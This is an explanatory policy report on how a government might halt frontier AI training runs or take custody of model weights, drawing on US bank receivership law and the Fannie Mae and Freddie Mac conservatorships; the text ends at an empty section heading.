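# Halting frontier AI training runs and taking government custody of model weights

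## What does it mean to halt a training run and take custody of the weights?

Halting a training run means making an AI developer stop the computation that is producing a new model or changing an existing one. Taking custody of a model's weights means putting the state, or someone it appoints, in control of who may copy, run, change or delete the numbers that the computation produced. These are the most severe measures a government could take against a frontier developer, short of criminal punishment. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest level of capability. American officials already have a routine for taking control of private firms at short notice. They close or run failing banks, and in 2008 they took charge of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Whether that routine could work for AI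 depends first on what the government would be taking.

### What a training run leaves behind

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program for combining them. A developer starts with random weights, feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Repeating this over trillions of words takes weeks or months. This first stage, called pre-training, gives the model its basic abilities, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) calls it the most expensive and time-consuming part of building one. Later stages adjust the same weights further. One of these is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards successful answers or actions. All of these stages count as training because they change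 the weights. Running the finished model to produce answers, called inference, does not change them.

During a run the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, usually with the extra data needed to resume training. Chips fail often in a cluster of many thousands, and without checkpoints a failure could erase weeks of work. Checkpoints also make a halt reversible. The run can resume from the last one a day or a year later, so a developer ordered to stop loses time and money but keeps the model. A checkpoint from late in a run is already a working model, even if the developer had planned to improve it for another month.

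Training a frontier model takes far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic, while the finished model can run on a single cluster of only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, or a trillion numbers at one byte each, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Barnett adds that ordinary training already puts many copies of the weights on different machines and saves numerous checkpoints, so there is no single original even before anyone releases or steals the model.

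Holding the weights therefore comes close to holding the model. Someone who has them, along with the program and suitable chips, can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further, whether to add abilities or remove restraints. For example, in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Perez (2026) explains in *The Law of Stop* that the two were the same model, but Fable 5 sat behind classifiers, separate filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Someone with the weights could have run the model without those filters.

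A state that had the weights might still be unable to make much use of them for some time if it lacked engineers who know how to serve the model, or enough chips to serve it to many users.

### Four different acts

People who talk about a government "taking over" an AI company may mean any of four acts, which differ in what the state takes and what the developer is still allowed to do.

| Act | What changes hands | What the developer may still do |
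|---|---|---|
| Halt order | Nothing | Keep its weights and checkpoints; run, sell and study the models it already has |
| Preservation order | Nothing | Run the model, and train new versions from copies, as long as the listed weights and records stay unchanged |
| Custody | Control over copying, running, changing and deleting the weights | Keep its title, staff, chips and other business; use the weights only as the custodian permits |
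| Ownership (nationalization) | Title to the weights, or to the whole company | Whatever the new owner allows; the former owners may have a claim to payment |

How much a halt order stops depends on how it is worded. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. According to UA.News, its smaller-scale research continued, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that this would make up for some of the lost time. A government order that named only the pre-training run would still allow such research, as well as reinforcement learning on older models. An order against all training would shut down much of the company's research. Under either order, the developer could still run its finished models and use them to help design a successor. Amodei has proposed a rule to limit that use. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost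 of an Axios story, describes it as a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Unlike a halt order, such a rule restricts what a company does with weights it already has.

Preservation orders come from litigation, where courts tell the parties to keep documents that may be evidence. With AI, an investigator would want the weights and logs preserved to find out later which checkpoint behaved dangerously and what the staff knew at the time. But a developer that discovered a dangerous model might want to delete it immediately, and the order would require keeping it. The law gives little guidance on this conflict. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven had binding requirements to stop a system and none fully specified what a developer must preserve after a stop.

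Custody is harder to define, because weights can be copied without being taken away. If an agency copies a developer's weights, the developer still has its own set and can carry on as before. Custody therefore requires control of the existing copies, including the developer's. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to frontier models than the US government has. Even then, China would not have custody, because the companies would still have their own copies. Nor can a government take useful custody of a model whose weights the developer has published. Developers lose control of weights when they publish them, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and after that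 a state can no longer gain exclusive control.

Some existing arrangements resemble custody but fall well short of it. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models, reportedly with safeguards reduced or switched off so that the center can test for dangerous abilities (Engadget, *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access*). The agreements do not give the center control over who else runs the models. Protecting weights is also different from taking custody of them. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) want Washington to treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A government could accept that responsibility and guard the weights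 against theft while still leaving the company free to decide what the models do.

Most people who call for nationalization, as Ackerman (2026) does in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, mean state ownership. But a state can have either ownership or custody without the other. It could control a set of weights for six months and then hand control back without ever taking title. It could also acquire every share in a company but leave the same managers in charge of the same servers and passwords, in which case it would own the weights without having secured them. In an emergency, custody matters more because it determines who can run and copy the model, while ownership determines who profits from the model and who has the final say over it in the long run.

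### Custody as the last step of a ladder

A government that can stop training might still want the weights, because a halt order does nothing about models that already exist. Barnett argues that restraint becomes far harder once a dangerous model exists, because the authorities then have to worry about every small cluster that could run it, rather than a limited number of very large ones. Such models may already exist. According to Axios reporting reposted by Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. This is a belief among staff, not a test result, but if they are right, stopping the next run would leave those models in place.

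Barnett's minimum response to a catastrophically dangerous model is to monitor what the developer runs and watch for attempts to exfiltrate the weights. The danger alone therefore does not justify government custody, which also requires that monitoring be insufficient. The developer might be unable to keep thieves out or might refuse to follow instructions, or the model might be too dangerous for the company to run even with inspectors on site. Much of the disagreement over custody is about whether any of these could be true and whether officials could know it in time.

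Under the American rule of prompt corrective action, which Congress enacted in 1991, bank supervisors must apply stricter measures as a bank's capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer) falls through fixed levels. A bank that falls below the first level must limit its growth and submit a plan for rebuilding its capital. At lower levels, supervisors can force it to raise money or replace its managers. At the lowest level, they normally take the bank over. The rule binds supervisors as well as banks. In the 1980s, officials let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew in the meantime.

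No legislature has built such a ladder for AI, but proposals exist for many of the steps. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows the most from banking. Mehta would score each model on how much damage it could do, how many hours of expert testing it has had and how consistently it behaves safely under pressure. As the scores worsened, controls would tighten. They include cutting the model off from networks, restricting its tools, slowing its deployment and requiring audits. Mehta also adapts the "living will", a bank's advance plan for its own orderly closure, into a plan for shutting down a dangerous model. The controls do not include takeover, and Mehta wants the weights kept out of the reports that companies would send to the government, for fear that officials might abuse them.

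Other proposals describe measures short of taking custody of the weights. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper on how a state might supervise the most capable models, would let a supervisor demand information, inspect sites, require audits and publicly name developers that break the rules. It also raises the possibility of barring those developers from the market. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) lists corrections a developer can make after release, from restricting particular users, features or purposes to shutting the model down. Amodei's proposals would also let the government block releases or training.

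From least to most severe, the measures would begin with information and audits. Restrictions on who may use a model, and for what, would come next, followed by a refusal to allow release and then by limits on growth, such as a cap on computing power or a compulsory delay before the next model. A halt order would follow, together with a preservation order, and custody would come last.

Custody is the highest step because it is the most intrusive and because all the lower steps rely on the developer to do what it is told. Custody does not, which is why it is used only when restrictions on release, access and growth have failed or come too late. A developer might evade a halt order, for example, or the dangerous model might already exist by the time anyone recognizes the danger.

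The second possibility is a problem for the ladder. Mehta points out that AI capabilities move in cycles of weeks to quarters, while credit cycles run for years. A developer might go from the first step to the last before a supervisor had finished reading the first audit. For the milder controls, Mehta proposes combining gradual tightening with triggers that take effect at once when a model crosses a danger threshold fixed in advance. A ladder ending in custody would similarly need to let the supervisor skip steps, but then the rule would bind the supervisor less tightly, and the developer would lose the warning that a bank gets.

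### The position in December 2026

Governments have already used some of the lower steps, in no set order. DiMolfetta's *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (2026) reports that a US export-control directive led Anthropic to disable its two most capable models for all customers in June 2026. The company kept the weights and later restored the service. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The government approved access to the preview customer by customer, according to a Guardian report cited in SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). By October the administration had an unpublished framework that Conner (2026) regards as de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. These measures govern release and access but do not transfer control of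 anyone's weights.

The known halts to training have come from the companies themselves. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September. Anthropic followed with a postponement in November, which Amodei said was not prompted by a safety incident and would be extended if progress on security was unsatisfactory by January. Amodei wants the rules in law partly because a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it likes. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, objects even to Amodei's narrower plan, arguing that large laboratories could absorb its costs and small firms could not.

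Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's repost. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Justice Department set up a task force on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Its duties, as set out in *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (National Law Review, 2026), are to coordinate investigations and lawsuits, recommend enforcement priorities and advise on legislation, and do not include holding model weights.

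As of early December 2026, no public report describes a government taking control of a frontier model's weights from its developer. It could have happened under a classified arrangement, but officials considering the step would still have no public AI precedent to follow.

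## How do governments take over failing banks, and what did they do with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac?

Two federal statutes govern how officials handle a failing American bank. The prompt corrective action rule, 12 U.S.C. § 1831o, sets out when supervisors must step in. Section 1821 sets out what they may do then and gives most of the powers to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits from a fund the banks pay into. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are not banks and have no insured depositors, so Congress wrote a separate law for them, modeled closely on the bank rules. It passed in July 2008, and the government used it within six weeks.

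### When supervisors must act

Congress gave prompt corrective action a single purpose, which is to deal with troubled banks at the lowest long-term cost to the insurance fund. Under the text in govinfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, banks fall into five categories according to how much capital they hold, and supervisors set most of the boundaries by regulation. The federal banking agencies all use the same main ratios:

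| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity Tier 1 | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
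| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets, whatever the other ratios | | | |

The first three ratios divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which a Treasury bond is weighted at zero and an ordinary business loan at its full value. They differ in what counts as capital. Common equity Tier 1 is mostly common shares and retained profits, Tier 1 adds some preferred shares, and total capital adds certain long-term debts and reserves for bad loans. The leverage ratio divides Tier 1 capital by total assets, with no weighting for risk. A bank that falls below the threshold for any of the four drops to the lower category.

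Congress set the line at 2 percent, and supervisors may set a higher one but not a lower one. Tangible equity leaves out assets such as goodwill, which are worth little in a failure. A bank with $10 billion in assets reaches the line when its tangible equity falls to $200 million, and a further 2 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe that out. The aim is to take the bank over while it still has some equity left, so that the owners bear the loss rather than the insurance fund.

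Some restrictions apply well before that. No bank may pay a dividend that would leave it undercapitalized. Once a bank is undercapitalized, it generally has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and the supervisor generally has 60 days to rule on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee that the bank will follow the plan, with its liability limited to 5 percent of the bank's assets. Until the supervisor accepts the plan, the bank may not grow, and it needs approval to buy another company, open a branch or enter a new line of business.

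At the next level down, the supervisor must make the bank do at least one of the following: sell new shares or merge with another bank, shrink, stop a risky activity, get rid of a subsidiary, or dismiss directors and senior executives. The law presumes that the supervisor will force a share sale or a merger unless it determines that neither would help. The bank cannot pay senior executives bonuses without the supervisor's written approval.

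Sixty days after crossing the 2 percent line, a bank must stop paying its subordinated debt, which ranks behind its other debts. Within 90 days of crossing the line, the supervisor must appoint a receiver or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator. The supervisor may take a different action if the FDIC concurs and the supervisor documents why that action would serve the purpose of the law better, but this decision lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized, on average, during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it crossed the line, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. Even then, the bank can avoid receivership if it has positive net worth, is keeping to an approved plan, is profitable or has earnings on a sustainable upward path, and is reducing its share of bad loans. The head of the supervising agency and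 the chair of the FDIC must also both certify that they do not expect the bank to fail.

Supervisors have some discretion to act on factors other than capital. If a supervisor finds a bank in an unsafe condition, after notice and a chance for a hearing, it may treat the bank roughly as if it were one category lower. This power cannot put a bank in the critical category, so it cannot start the 90-day clock. But section 1821 lists other grounds for appointing a receiver, including a bank's inability to pay its depositors, the concealment of its records and the consent of its own board. A bank can therefore enter receivership without its capital ratios ever having fallen below the thresholds, as Silicon Valley Bank did.

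The law also puts pressure on supervisors. If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the agency that supervised it must report within six months on why the bank failed and how good the supervision was. The public can obtain the report.

### A closing weekend

The authority that chartered a failing bank closes it. This is the state banking department for a state bank and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, for a national bank. The authority revokes the bank's right to do business and appoints the FDIC as receiver, usually on a Friday evening so that the FDIC has the weekend to work before customers expect the bank to reopen. In an ordinary failure, the FDIC has known for weeks that the bank would close. It has already valued the loans, shown the books to possible buyers in confidence and collected their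 bids. The law normally requires it to choose the arrangement that costs the insurance fund least.

When the FDIC becomes receiver for a failed bank, it takes legal control in one step. Under the *Federal Deposit Insurance Act*, as posted on the agency's website, the FDIC succeeds "by operation of law" to all the bank's rights, titles, powers and privileges, and to those that its stockholders, depositors, officers and directors hold with respect to the bank, so nobody has to sign a transfer. The directors cannot overrule the receiver because it now holds their powers. Congress used nearly the same clause in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act (section 5390 in the govinfo text), which lets the FDIC act as receiver for large financial companies other than banks.

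Section 1821 also bars courts from restraining the FDIC in its work as receiver. Under the federal provisions, a bank that believes its closure was unlawful has only 30 days to sue, and by then another bank has often taken over its branches. Congress accepted that an owner might win too late to get the bank back, because the alternative was to let depositors pull out their money while the courts heard the case.

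Over the weekend the FDIC's staff secure the records and computer systems and reconcile the accounts, mostly with the help of the bank's own employees. Usually a buyer takes on the deposits and some or all of the loans, and depositors become the buyer's customers on Monday. When no buyer is ready, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary national bank that takes over the deposits and runs the business until it is sold. It may last two years, and the FDIC may extend that by up to three more. If neither route works, the FDIC pays the insured depositors.

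The receiver then sells what remains and pays claims in a fixed order: its own costs, depositors, general creditors, subordinated creditors and, last, shareholders. If the FDIC has already paid insured depositors, it takes their place in that order. Suppose the assets of a small failed bank sell for $90 million. After the receiver pays $2 million for its costs and $82 million to depositors, $6 million is left. If general creditors are owed $12 million, they get 50 cents on the dollar, and subordinated creditors and shareholders get nothing.

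### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and served mostly technology start-ups and their investors. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and would try to raise $2.25 billion in new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, and by Friday morning they had requested another $100 billion. Together, these amounts were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Customers had good reason to hurry because about 94 percent of the deposits were above the insurance limit. California's Department of Financial Protection and Innovation closed the bank that morning, without waiting for the end of the business day, and appointed the FDIC as receiver.

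The bank's last reported capital category was "well capitalized", the highest of the five. None of the deadlines in section 1831o had started, and regulators took over the bank because it could not pay what it owed.

The capital ratios did not reflect the problem because accounting rules let a bank carry bonds at cost if it means to hold them until they mature. The bank had bought long-term government-backed securities when interest rates were low, and their market value fell as rates rose. The parent company's annual report for 2022 disclosed that the bonds carried at cost were worth about $15 billion less than their carrying value, against total equity of about $16 billion. Subtracting that loss, and ignoring taxes, leaves about $1 billion of equity on nearly $200 billion of assets, or around half of 1 percent. At market prices, the bank was therefore below the 2 percent line months before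 regulators closed it.

The run happened so fast that the FDIC did not have its usual weeks to line up bidders. It first announced that insured depositors would have their money by Monday, while uninsured depositors would get a partial payment and a certificate for the rest. Over the weekend, officials began to fear that companies would miss payrolls and that depositors would run on other banks. On Sunday the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC invoked the systemic risk exception, which allows the FDIC to set aside the least-cost rule. Using it requires the agreement of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury secretary, who must first consult the president. The agencies promised to protect every depositor in full, but not shareholders or certain unsecured creditors.

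On Monday, March 13, the FDIC moved all the deposits and substantially all the assets to a bridge bank. It chose Tim Mayopoulos, who had run Fannie Mae for six years of its conservatorship, to lead the new bank. Reuters reported that employees were offered 45 days' work at 1.5 times their salary. On March 26, First Citizens Bank agreed to buy the business, 16 days after the closure. It took about $72 billion of assets at a discount of $16.5 billion, and the receiver kept about $90 billion in securities and other assets.

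The FDIC first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost the insurance fund about $20 billion. The Federal Reserve's inspector general put the cost at an estimated $16.1 billion in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The FDIC recovered the cost of protecting uninsured depositors through a special charge, mainly on large banks.

### Does acting on capital reduce losses?

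Auditors had noticed the same weakness twelve years before Silicon Valley Bank failed. In *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the bank failures that followed the 2008 crisis. Every bank that went through prompt corrective action for falling capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those at failed banks that had never gone through the process. GAO's explanation was that bad lending hurts a bank's earnings and the quality of its loans before it reduces capital, so by the time capital falls, it may be too late to save the bank.

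The inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve reached a similar view in a joint evaluation of the rule that year. They judged that the agencies had generally applied the law as written and that the law had somewhat strengthened supervision, but that the trigger came too late to prevent large losses.

The rule may still be useful, because GAO compared only failed banks with one another and so left out any bank that raised capital in time because it feared falling into the next category. There is evidence of such banks. In a 2001 article in the *Journal of Banking & Finance*, Aggarwal and Jacques found that both weak and adequately capitalized banks raised their capital ratios after the rule came in. Supervisors also told GAO that the process made closures more orderly. The rule seems to have been better at prompting banks to raise capital than at limiting losses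 at those that did not, although neither study could measure how much worse the losses would have been without the rule.

The 2023 failures led to a different complaint, that supervisors had seen trouble and responded slowly. The Federal Reserve's own review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for its peers. Fed staff had identified that the bank managed its interest-rate risk and cash needs poorly, but had not forced it to fix these problems. GAO examined the supervision of the failed banks in *More Timely Escalation of Supervisory Action Needed* (2024) and asked Congress to consider triggers, not based on capital, that would compel early action against unsafe practices.

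Any measure that replaced capital would have its own drawbacks. A finding that management is poor is harder to check than a capital ratio and easier for bankers to dispute or lobby against, and supervisors may be reluctant to start a fight over it. Congress chose capital in 1991 partly to avoid these problems, and accepted that capital ratios lag behind a bank's actual condition.

### The 2008 conservatorships

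Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. Congress chartered both companies, but private shareholders owned them. Investors generally assumed that the government would rescue them, so the companies could borrow cheaply. By 2008 they owned or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages while holding little capital. That July, as defaults rose, their supervisor, James Lockhart, described both as adequately capitalized, the highest category under the rules at the time.

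On July 30 President Bush signed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act (HERA). According to the Treasury Department's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026), part of the government's annual accounts, the act created a stronger supervisor, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), and authorized the Treasury secretary to support the companies financially. The old supervisor could appoint a conservator but not a receiver, and it could not have paid for a rescue. FHFA could appoint either, and the Treasury could provide the money.

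HERA sorted the companies into capital categories much like those for banks. In the lower categories, FHFA's director could order the election of a new board, dismiss executives or require new ones (govinfo). The director could also reclassify a significantly undercapitalized company as critically undercapitalized, which bank supervisors cannot do. The takeover power is in section 4617, headed "Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities" (Justia). Neither company was in that category in September 2008, but the section lists a dozen grounds for a takeover, including the consent of the company's own board.

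On Friday, September 5, Lockhart, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve Chairman Ben Bernanke met the two chief executives. The officials made clear that they would act with or without the companies' consent. Both boards consented on Saturday. HERA made consenting easier by protecting directors from shareholder lawsuits for agreeing in good faith. FHFA announced the conservatorships on Sunday, September 7, before Asian markets opened, 39 days after the president signed the law.

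FHFA became conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rather than receiver, so the companies stayed open. By law, it took over all the powers of the companies and of their shareholders, officers and directors, as a bank's conservator does. It replaced both chief executives, stopped dividends on the existing shares and later handed daily management to new boards, which it could overrule. Most employees kept their jobs and went on buying mortgages. Shareholders kept their shares but could no longer vote. The choice of conservatorship mattered later because it left open shareholder claims that a receiver would have settled.

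The money came from a contract between the Treasury and each company, which FHFA signed the same day on the company's behalf. If a company's liabilities exceeded its assets at the end of a quarter, the Treasury would pay it the difference. In return, the Treasury received one million senior preferred shares in each company. These ranked ahead of all other shares, paid a 10 percent dividend, and gave the Treasury an initial claim of $1 billion on each company, which grew by a dollar for every dollar the company drew. The Treasury also received warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, for 79.9 percent of each company's common stock at a nominal price. The usual explanation for the 79.9 percent figure is that at 80 percent, the government might have had to put the companies' debts on its own books.

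Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lost about $109 billion in 2008 alone, and the Treasury had to raise its initial funding limit of $100 billion per company. They drew $191.5 billion in total, according to PolicyRisk's *Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac in Conservatorship*, an online reference page, and by 2025 they had paid the Treasury more than $300 billion.

### The profit sweep and the lawsuits

By 2012 the 10 percent dividend came to almost $19 billion a year. In some quarters the companies had to borrow from the Treasury to pay it the dividend, which used up part of the Treasury's funding commitment and worried the investors who relied on it. In August the Treasury and FHFA changed the terms so that, from the start of 2013, each company would pay the Treasury its entire net worth above a small reserve every quarter. A company that made no profit would owe nothing. The reserve started at $3 billion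 and was scheduled to decline toward zero, according to the Treasury Department note.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made large profits almost immediately. House prices recovered, and Fannie Mae wrote back onto its books more than $50 billion in tax benefits it had assumed it would never use. The two companies paid the Treasury about $130 billion in 2013. The contract treated these payments as dividends, not repayment, so the companies could pay the Treasury far more than they had drawn and still owe the full original amount.

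Shareholders sued, arguing that a conservator's job is to preserve a company and that giving away all its profits as they arrive does not do that. The government replied that the old arrangement was draining its funding commitment, that it had carried all the risk since 2008, and that the shares would have been worthless without its support.

In *Perry Capital v. Mnuchin* (2017) the federal appeals court in Washington threw out most of the case but let some breach-of-contract claims go forward. HERA contains the same bar on court interference as the banking law, and the majority read FHFA's powers as broad enough to cover the sweep. Judge Janice Rogers Brown dissented, arguing that an agency that strips a company of its profits has stopped acting as a conservator, so it cannot claim a conservator's protection.

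In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court agreed with the government on the statutory question. HERA allows FHFA to act in what it determines to be the best interests of the company "or the Agency", much as the banking law lets the FDIC weigh its own interests alongside those of the bank and its depositors. The Court reasoned that FHFA could therefore put the public's interest in a stable mortgage market ahead of the shareholders' interest, and could reasonably have thought that the sweep served the public's interest. The Court agreed with the shareholders that HERA unconstitutionally barred the president from removing FHFA's director without cause, but it refused to undo the sweep on that ground. President Biden replaced the director the same day.

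In August 2023, however, a jury in Washington found that FHFA had breached the implied promise of good faith in the shareholders' contracts by agreeing to the sweep. The jury awarded $612.4 million, based on how far the share prices fell when the sweep became public. The judge later added interest, bringing the total to about $812 million, and upheld the verdict in 2025. FHFA appealed.

These cases show anyone designing a similar power that letting a conservator act in its own interest gives it very wide freedom, and that barring injunctions leaves shareholders with little except money, years later. The jury's award was also small, at about half of 1 percent of the disputed amount. In *Collins* the Court noted that the companies had paid at least $124 billion more under the sweep than the old terms would have required. Whether the Constitution entitles owners to more is a separate question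 from what the statute and the contracts require.

### Eighteen years on

Nobody in 2008 presented the arrangement as permanent. Susan Wachter, a professor of real estate and finance at the Wharton School, doubts that anyone imagined the companies would still be in conservatorship 18 years later (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie faces new uncertainty*). The Treasury Department still says in its accounts that it does not expect the companies' relationship with the government to be permanent, but Congress has never passed a law to end the arrangement.

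The companies are healthy. Fannie Mae's *2Q 2026 Multifamily Earnings Highlights* (2026) reports the company's 34th profitable quarter in a row and a net worth of $116.5 billion at the end of June. Fannie Mae earned $4.2 billion in the third quarter, according to Mortgage News Daily's *AI Governance, License Renewal, Servicing Transfer, SOC Products; Fannie Earnings*.

For years the terms of the rescue kept the companies from building the capital they needed to leave conservatorship. FHFA suspended their capital requirements in September 2008, according to its page for the *2026 Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Results* (2026), and the sweep then took whatever they earned. The first real change came in 2019. The Treasury let Fannie Mae keep $25 billion and Freddie Mac $20 billion, and a month later FHFA published a plan to prepare them for release, according to the Congressional Research Service's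 *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2020). A further agreement in January 2021 let them keep all their earnings until they meet their full capital requirement.

Real Estate Roundtable's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Future of Housing Finance*, a paper from an industry group, puts Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's combined net worth at $179 billion in early 2026, still well short of the $328 billion requirement. They added about $27 billion in the government's 2025 fiscal year. At that rate, closing the gap would take another five and a half years if the requirement stays the same.

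Waiting does little for the old shareholders, because each dollar of earnings that the Treasury lets the companies keep adds a dollar to its senior claim. That claim had reached $360.3 billion by September 2025, about twice the companies' combined net worth. Before private investors put in new money, somebody has to decide how much of the claim the Treasury will forgive, convert into shares or insist on. Each choice moves tens of billions of dollars between taxpayers and the investors who bought the old shares, often cheaply and in the hope of a favorable exit. KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) notes that some of those who stand to gain are key supporters of President Trump.

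The Trump administration spent more than a year looking for a way out of the conservatorships. It initially planned to sell 5 to 15 percent of the shares at a valuation of about $500 billion, but in February 2026 FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, said "we don't have to do that" (Murray, 2026, *Federal Housing Chief Signals Administration May Skip Fannie, Freddie IPOs*). In June Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Delouya reports that Jaret Seiberg, a housing policy analyst at TD Cowen, told clients he did not see how a difficult exit could succeed if Pulte spent most of his time on national security. Trump insisted that a share sale was still possible but "not a rush" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump Says US Still Weighing Share Sale for Fannie, Freddie*). By November, Pascus (2026) was describing the effort as a failure in *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie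 Mae and Freddie Mac*.

The delay is partly due to caution, because the two companies stand behind roughly 70 percent of American home loans and many economists expect mortgage rates to rise if investors doubt the government's backing. But the government has also found the companies useful. Since 2012 they have collected an extra fee on the mortgages they guarantee, which Congress introduced to pay for a payroll tax cut, and in fiscal 2025 they passed $6.4 billion of it to the Treasury. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing-Finance Reform* reports that Trump directed them to buy $200 billion of mortgage securities to lower borrowing costs. Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Executive Order Addresses Mortgage Insurance, Title Insurance Costs* (2026) describes an October 2026 executive order that directed them to work on reducing the cost of mortgage and title insurance. Congress could have imposed the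 fee on private companies, but the securities purchases would have been much harder to arrange with an independent board.

KIOS reports that Pulte, FHFA's director, fired many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both, even though federal law bars him from holding any position at either one. FHFA maintains that he has the authority. Congress designed FHFA to be an independent conservator, but it now answers to the White House because the *Collins* decision lets the president dismiss its director at will.

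### What made the takeovers work, and what went wrong

Officials could act over a weekend in both 2008 and 2023 because the law already gave them the power. A bank accepts the possibility of receivership when it takes out deposit insurance, and its creditors lend on that understanding. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had much less warning, but Congress still passed the statute in July, before the seizure. It specified which official would decide, listed the grounds and limited how far courts could intervene. Without it, Paulson would have had to ask Congress for the power in September while investors were selling.

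Having a standing agency mattered almost as much. The FDIC closed 465 banks between 2008 and 2012, and its staff were so practiced that most closures got little news coverage outside the towns concerned. FHFA had never taken over a company, but it inherited people who had supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for years. Their task was also much less demanding than an FDIC closing team's, because a conservator that keeps a business running does not have to value it, break it up or sell it in two days.

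Depositors stay with a bridge bank because the FDIC backs it, and investors kept buying Fannie Mae's securities because the Treasury had promised to cover any shortfall. In September 2025, $254.1 billion of the Treasury's commitment remained unused. That commitment is also part of the reason ending the conservatorships never became urgent.

The takeovers also depended on employees staying. The government removed a few executives and relied on thousands of others who knew the systems. A failed bank needs those employees only until it is sold, but keeping them is harder in a long conservatorship. Fannie Mae warns in its risk disclosures, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, that government control, limits on pay and an uncertain future put it at a disadvantage in competing for talent. Loan processing can survive some turnover, but a custodian of an AI model would depend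 on a far smaller group of people, most of whom could find another job within days.

The capital triggers were supposed to make supervisors act early, but they failed in both cases. Silicon Valley Bank was in the top capital category when it collapsed, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had been in theirs two months before the government seized them. Officials used broader powers to take over all three, though late, based on the bank's inability to pay and the consent of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. If the law had included only the capital triggers, officials would have had to wait for the ratios to fall.

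The bank rules provide for ending government control much better than HERA does. A bridge bank expires after five years at most, and the FDIC sold Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank in about two weeks. HERA set no time limit on a conservatorship and required no one to propose an end to it. The drafters may have had good reasons, since a fixed date could have frightened investors during a crisis. But with no deadline, every administration since has been able to leave the decision to the next one. The only fixed date in the arrangement is September 7, 2028, when the Treasury's warrants expire, twenty years after the takeover.

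## How do model weights differ from a failed bank's balance sheet?

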